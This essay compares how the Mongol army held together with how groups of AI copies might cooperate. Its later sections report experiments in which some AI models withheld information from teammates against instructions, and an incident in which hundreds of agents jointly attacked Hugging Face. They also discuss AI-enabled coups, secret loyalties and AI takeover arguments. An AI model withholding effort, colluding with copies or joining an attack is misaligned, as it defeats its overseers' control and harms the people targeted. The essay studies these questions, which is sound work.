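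In 1259–60 Hüle'ü invaded Syria with a nominal 60,000 horsemen. He took Aleppo by force, and Damascus surrendered. In the spring of 1260 he left with most of the army, leaving his general Ketbugha with about 10,000 men. That summer the Mamluk sultan Qutuz executed the Mongol envoys and marched out of Egypt. On 3 September he met Ketbugha at Ayn Jalut, a spring in northern Palestine. The Mongols broke the Mamluks' left wing, but Qutuz rallied his men and charged. Ketbugha died, and the Mongols fled.

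Other things besides training helped the Mamluks win. Ketbugha's force included Georgians, Armenians and Syrians, and a Syrian prince on his left wing, al-Ashraf Musa, changed sides during the battle. The crusaders on the coast let the Mamluks pass and sent them food. The Mamluk amirs were not reliably loyal to their sultan, Qutuz. At the edge of the desert they refused to go on until he shamed them by saying that he would fight alone. On the way home a group of amirs, including his best general, Baybars, murdered him, and Baybars became sultan.

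The Mongol force was also small. Smith (1984), in *Ayn Jalut*, calls the usual explanation of the Mongol failure inaccurate or inadequate. In that explanation, Hüle'ü withdrew because the great khan Möngke had died and his brothers were fighting over the succession, and superior numbers then overwhelmed the troops he left. Some older books gave the Mamluks 120,000 men, but according to Smith (2005), in *Nomads on Ponies vs. Slaves on Horses*, that number comes from a mistranslation of a source whose figure was 12,000. The table follows the estimates that Smith gives or reports in this review of Reuven Amitai-Preiss's book on the wars between the Mamluks and the Mongols of Iran.

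| Battle | Mongol side | Mamluk side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayn Jalut, 1260 | 5,000–20,000 | 10,000–20,000 | Mamluks |
| Homs, 1281 | 40,000–50,000 | over 30,000 | Mamluks |
| Wadi al-Khaznadar, 1299 | 65,000 | perhaps half as many | Mongols |
| Marj al-Suffar, 1303 | nominally 30,000 | unknown | Mamluks |

The Mongols won only one of the four battles, and in that one they probably had about twice as many men as the Mamluks. This is too little evidence to prove much, and the figures are rough, but nothing in it suggests that a Mongol army was better than a Mamluk one of the same size.

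Smith thinks the Mongol army at Ayn Jalut was worse than the Mamluk army, because the Mamluks had better weapons, horses and training. A Mongol on a galloping pony shot about once every four seconds and had to be within some thirty yards to shoot accurately. A trained Mamluk on a standing horse could shoot three arrows in a second and a half and hit a target at seventy-five yards. He also had armour, a sword and a lance, and his horse weighed about 1,000 pounds, compared with 600 for the Mongol pony. Amitai-Preiss considers the two armies nearly equal, partly because many of the sultan's soldiers had no such training. Smith's archery figures also come from training manuals, which describe what an instructor hoped for. But if he is even partly right, better weapons helped defeat an army famous for its organisation at Ayn Jalut.

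The decimal system helped the Mongols more before the fighting began than during it. For the campaign of 1299 Ghazan, the Mongol ruler of Iran, called up five thousand men from each of thirteen *tümens*. This order was easy to give and check, and it allowed every contingent to arrive at full strength while leaving enough men behind to guard the pastures. But the system did not stop a khan from appointing a poor general. At Homs in 1281 an inexperienced prince shared the command with two generals. Over half the army was in the right wing, which chased the Mamluk left so far that it lost contact with the rest, and the Mongols retreated after the prince was hurt.

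Ghazan's army won in Syria but left in the spring of 1300. Smith argues that Syria could not support the army through the summer. At five ponies per man, it had 325,000 animals, which needed 1.6 million US gallons (about six million litres) of water a day. By his estimate, the river at Damascus carries about 1.1 million gallons a day in the dry season, and the river at Aleppo carries less. The army could have watered its animals at the Orontes near Homs, but the grass there would have run out in about six months.

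He thinks something similar happened in 1260, and Hüle'ü blamed a lack of fodder. Amitai-Preiss doubts this, because Syria had plenty of grazing and farmland that the Mongols had not touched. A shortage of grass would explain why Hüle'ü took many of his men away better than it would explain why he left so few. He may have misjudged the Egyptians, or wanted his troops near Azerbaijan, which his cousins of the Golden Horde also claimed. The Mongols of Iran had to keep a large part of their army facing those cousins for decades, so quarrels within Chinggis Khan's family protected Egypt too.

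### Other explanations

Smith thinks that the Mongols' many spare horses let them outrun a Mamluk charge and usually choose when to attack. The same advantage must have helped them against the Jin and the Khwarazm Shah. But the Kereyid and the Naiman were herders with spare horses too, so the horses cannot explain how Temüjin beat them. Having so many horses also made his successors dependent on grass and water, as they found in Syria.

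**Captured engineers.** The *Yuan shi* records that a Mongol officer told Chinggis Khan that catapults were the most important weapon against cities. In 1214 the khan put him in charge of the catapult crews, and he trained more than five hundred men. Later conquests depended greatly on them. Without such men, and the Chinese and Muslim specialists who joined them, the Mongols would have had to starve out most of the cities they stormed. But the engineers came after the first victories in the field, so they help explain the Mongols' continued success more than its beginning.

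**Divided enemies.** Al-Nasawi, who served the Khwarazm Shah's son Jalal al-Din as a secretary, thought that the Shah's great mistake in 1219 was to scatter his army among the cities instead of meeting the Mongols with all of it. The Shah had reason to fear his own commanders, many of whom were his mother's relatives. The Jin faced a Kitan rebellion in 1212, and the next year one of their own generals killed the emperor. Chinggis Khan did not cause most of these divisions, but he could exploit them because his commanders did not desert him in the same way, which the organisation of his army helps explain.

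**Terror.** Ibn al-Athir, writing in Mosul during the first invasions, repeats a story about an unarmed Mongol who told a prisoner to put his head on the ground and stay there, went to fetch a sword, and killed him. Fear of this kind must have led many cities to surrender. It worked best on people who thought that surrender would save them. By 1260 the Mamluks had good reason to doubt this, and Smith agrees with Amitai-Preiss that they kept fighting when parts of their line gave way because they knew their situation was desperate.

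Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014), in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, used tree rings to reconstruct 1,112 years of wet and dry conditions. They found that moisture persisted from 1211 to 1225, a fifteen-year run unmatched in the last thousand years. According to Inside Science, a science news service, they also compared the rings with satellite data on Mongolia's vegetation from 1980 to 2010 to check that good years for trees were good years for grass. More grass would have fed more horses and herds, and made it easier to keep a large army together.

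The rain began seven years after Temüjin had beaten the Kereyid and the Naiman and five years after the quriltai, so it cannot have helped him win those wars. *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households*, which tests the rain explanation with a model of herding families, notes that Mongolia also had a drought from 1180 to 1190. The drought might have made the wars of Temüjin's youth worse, but it would have weakened him as much as his rivals. In the model, families are more likely to form large, stable networks when pasture is good, so the rain could have helped Chinggis Khan hold together a people he had already united.

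Hessl herself told Scientific American's *Rise of Genghis Khan Linked to Unusual Rains in Mongolia* that climate "certainly wasn't the only thing shaping events". Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, found that the years from 1230 to 1238 were among the driest in more than a thousand years on the plains of eastern Europe, just before and during the Mongol conquest of the Rus'. They suggest that drought weakened farming states and gave the cavalry hard ground to ride on. They also write that the Mongolian plateau was dry from 1218 to 1260, which is hard to reconcile with wet years there until 1225. Rain at home and drought abroad might both have helped the Mongols, but a theory that explains victories by either kind of weather is difficult to test.

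### What historians credit to organisation

Smith thinks the decimal units weakened rival chiefs and were easier to command than the old camps, but he makes these claims about the years when Temüjin was building the army. When he turns to Syria, he writes mostly about numbers, ponies, weapons and water.

Smith does give one example of how control in battle helped. When an enemy charged, archers who had shot and turned back needed room to run. The larger the army, the more easily its front ranks ran into those behind, causing confusion. Smith says the Mongols exploited this against the Jin, the Tanguts of Xi Xia and, in 1223, the Rus' and Qipchaqs at the Kalka river. Small units that kept their intervals would have been less likely to collide in this way, but the argument depends partly on his reconstruction of their drill.

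In a 2006 article on the training of steppe armies, May argues more broadly that the Mongols used much the same weapons and tactics as earlier nomads, and that training and discipline set them apart. His argument fits the evidence for the ring hunt and the field orders of §199 better than it fits the battle of 1204, which came only months after Temüjin had formed his thousands.

In *The Mongols* (1986), Morgan thinks that Chinggis Khan had to find his new army something to do, or it would soon have broken up into the old feuds. The conquests brought in plunder, herds and new commands, which gave ambitious men a reason to stay. Conquest may therefore have been as much a cause of the army's unity as a result of its organisation.

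## Would groups of AI copies have the cohesion the Mongols had to build?

Chinggis Khan held his army together with shared plunder, hereditary commands and the threat of execution. Some writers on AI risk think a large group of AI systems could stay united without these. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a file of numbers, so its owner can run thousands of copies at once. If one copy works hard and follows orders, the others presumably will too.

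### The case for united copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a version of Google staffed entirely by AI. The company could make as many copies of its best engineer as it could afford to run, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central AI would absorb what the copies learned and send out new ones. The copies could also share their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words, which Patel thinks would nearly end misunderstanding.

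Patel concludes that such a firm would have no internal "principal-agent problem", which is what economists call it when the person doing a job wants something different from the person who assigned it. Temüjin had this problem with Altan and Quchar over the Tatar booty. But Patel expects the problem to get worse between the firm and its outside shareholders, who would know almost nothing about the company while its AI managers knew everything. He is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

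Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied similar reasoning to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their work and were loyal to one person, that person would need hardly anybody's consent. The three also warn that someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that other people use. Before 1206, a steppe lord's followers could check his power in a similar way by leaving him, as the Je'üriyet did.

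Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, had already used conquerors as a precedent for AI in a 2020 essay on Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He argued that small forces with fairly modest advantages in technology and cunning had taken over regions many times their size, so an AI might be able to take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. These conquerors were not especially united; followers of a rival Spanish captain murdered Pizarro in 1541. Kokotajlo mentions Genghis Khan only in passing, and Patel does not mention the Mongols, so neither claims that AI copies would resemble a Mongol army.

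### Would copies have older loyalties?

Temüjin had to absorb men who thought of themselves as Kereyid or Naiman, and people still used those names after his empire ended. Copies of one AI model have no kin or former lord, but their training gives them habits that differ a great deal from one company's models to another's.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model was a good predictor of how it would play. Copies of a model share its habits, so if the original would refuse to take part in a coup, most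 of its copies probably would refuse too, unless someone retrained them.

An army of AI models from different companies would be more like Baiju's, which mixed Mongols with foreign troops he did not trust. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models with one another in four games and found that models cooperated more when their internal workings were alike.

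Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested more directly whether a model treats a similar model as an ally. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never at 100. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision, but a change from never cooperating to always cooperating is too large to be chance.

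They use a little arithmetic to explain why similarity can matter. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both are planning to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If there is a probability *b* that the other, reasoning the same way, will also switch, then switching brings 2*b* points on average. That is better than the 1 point from defecting if *b* is more than a half. If both are planning to cooperate, a player who switches to defecting can expect 1 point with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2*b* on average. That is worse than the 2 points from cooperating, again if *b* is more than a half.

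Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. A player's choice is evidence of what a copy will do, but it does not cause the copy to do it. A player who counts only the effects of its own choice will defect against an exact copy of itself, as GPT-5.4 mini did. So whether copies cooperate depends on how they reason about one another as well as on how alike they are.

This may be why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models built to reason at length cooperated less than others in games where players could contribute to a common fund. But Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic, which makes Claude, in which more capable models were more inclined to treat their own choice as evidence of what a copy would choose. A model that reasons carefully might therefore exploit a stranger but cooperate with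 a copy of itself.

An AI would also need to recognise its copies. The models in Kundu's experiments were easy to fool. Gemini and Claude cooperated more when a similarity score was high, even when the researchers said that the score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. When models read another model's answers and reasoning on a very hard exam, they judged it to be much like themselves, although the answers often differed. Toghril lost his kingdom because he believed a false message from Temüjin's brother, and an enemy that could pass as a copy might win the same kind of trust.

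### Would copies desert?

An AI copy can stop helping its group, even though it cannot leave to join another lord as a Mongol could. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ran ten copies of one model together for twenty rounds. Each copy had tasks that needed information held by the others, and could share its own information without penalty and without losing it. The researchers told every copy to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue, so no copy had a reason to withhold information.

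Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of the tasks that perfect teamwork would have completed. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 65 per cent, o3-mini 50 per cent, and o3, a more capable model from the same company as o3-mini, only 17 per cent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues first made the computer send every request for information, so the copies only had to answer. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all scored below 20 per cent. When the computer answered the requests instead, all three scored above 90 per cent. They conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information.

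Oddly, o3-mini's score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when requests were automatic, which should have made its job easier. In the ordinary runs it had answered about 95 per cent of the requests it received, so something other than unwillingness, perhaps the number of requests, may have contributed to the fall.

The models that had withheld information got better results when they received a 10 per cent bonus for each piece they sent. Temüjin's rule on sharing booty had worked in much the same way. It is more surprising that copies of one program, with the same instructions, needed a similar incentive. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

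Copies can also join forces when nobody has told them to. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry with the evaluation group METR. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, think it is hard to tell from the public evidence whether the agents valued the group's success for its own sake or helped because it served other goals.

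An agent that helps its group for the group's sake should keep helping a copy whose interests conflict with its own, while an agent that helps because copies share its goals should stop when those goals diverge. On the steppe, Bo'orchu stayed with Temüjin through the worst years, while Jamuqa's last companions handed him over when his cause was lost. Both kinds of follower would have stayed while their lord was winning, so nobody could have told them apart then.

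### Would any copy want to be khan?

Altan thought he had a better claim to rule than Temüjin, and could call on his own followers to support it. AI copies have no noble descent, and none has a better claim to rule than another. Patel expects that managers and workers would want the same thing, which is most plausible on the question of who should rule.

But an army cannot give all its members the same job. Kundu and colleagues point out that two AI agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, supporting software and instructions. A commander and a scout would have different instructions, and after a day's work they would have different information. One might want to save fuel and the other to take a town, and each might have good reasons for thinking the other wrong. Chinggis Khan's generals could disagree about strategy without wanting his throne. The more dangerous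 rivalries were within his own family, because each prince had people and pastures to defend.

Something similar could happen to copies if their owner gave each one property. In Perrault and Wilder's test, every copy has its own account and pays ten credits a round for computing power. If its balance falls below zero, the system shuts it down permanently. The copy chooses between sets of paid tasks for itself and another copy or model. Perrault and Wilder found that the reasons for the models' behaviour differed substantially, and that changing the description of the task or the agent's role could change that behaviour dramatically. They warn against using any one set of results to predict what a model will do elsewhere.

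A person is more likely than the AI copies themselves to try to become a khan. Their owner would not need to look for officers without a following, as Chinggis Khan did. The owner, or a rival who secretly gained control of the copies, could change every officer's loyalty at once by changing the model behind them. Möngke, by contrast, had to purge the supporters of Ögedei's family one by one when he took the throne in 1251.

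### Shared errors and separate orders

When Shigi Qutuqu chose bad ground at Parwan, he lost one battle, and Chinggis Khan could later explain the mistake to him. If copies of one general commanded every army, each might choose the same kind of ground. Kundu and colleagues warn that systems which behave alike can fail together, for example in financial markets. They also cite research showing that models from different companies can be vulnerable to the same attacks. Copies of one model must be at greater risk, since an enemy who found wording that made one copy disobey could try it on the rest.

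Copies can also get in one another's way because they think alike. If ten people are guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden total, and they learn only that their sum is too high, they may all lower their guesses by the same amount. The next sum may then be too low, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) ran guessing games with groups of ten agents, and the model Qwen3 got stuck in loops of reasoning. Its reasoning often correctly identified that the group was oscillating, but it still could not settle on an answer. Making its output more random did not fix this. A Mongol thousand had experienced and inexperienced men in it, and some would have given way sooner than others.

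Copies can also differ too much, because a single line of instructions can change how they treat one another. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave each of two models ten points a round for twenty rounds. A model could keep its points or put some into a common pot, and the researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly. Each point put in returned 0.8 to the giver and 1.6 to the pair. In some games the researchers falsely told a model that its opponent was the same model.

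In the first version of the experiment, models instructed to put the common good first mostly contributed less when told they were playing themselves, while models instructed to maximise their own points mostly contributed more. Llama 4 did not follow this pattern. Long and Teplica then had four real copies of one model play together with the same instructions. This time Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to be public-spirited, contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing itself. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons among real copies were statistically significant.

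The findings are too mixed to show that AI copies generally help each other. A Mongol commander also behaved differently under different orders, but his loyalties did not depend on how the orders were worded. Copies serving different customers could encounter each other while following conflicting instructions, and would then have much less in common than their shared origin suggests.

### Where the comparison breaks down

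Chinggis Khan's methods worked on men who wanted things and feared losing them. He could give a commander a regiment to pass on to his children, or keep the man's son in the guard. Perrault and Wilder write that nobody knows what, if anything, models want. Researchers cannot pay models money, so they rely on a model's willingness to play along with imaginary credits. Collective punishment would be even harder to apply, because an owner can restart a copy after shutting it down, and it is unclear whether the shutdown would count as death.

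A company can also retrain a disobedient model and replace all its copies. Chinggis Khan had no such power over the loyalties a Merkit had grown up with, so he had to keep men's families close and wait for a new generation to grow up in the units of a thousand. We can therefore learn more from the comparison with copies about what commanders need from their followers than about how to get it.

The experiments are also very unlike an army. Most last a few minutes, involve between two and ten players, and use points with no value outside the game. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity helped much less when more than two players took part, which weakens the case that similarity alone would make thousands of copies act as one. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in far larger numbers than any of these experiments used.

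Time may matter as much as numbers. The Qara'unas grew from garrisons into a people within about a century. Copies that kept separate memories through months of different work might also grow apart, though nobody knows how far. Kundu and colleagues leave the question of how similarity changes over time to future research. Patel expects companies to deal with this by merging what the copies have learned, which would require every copy to keep reporting back.
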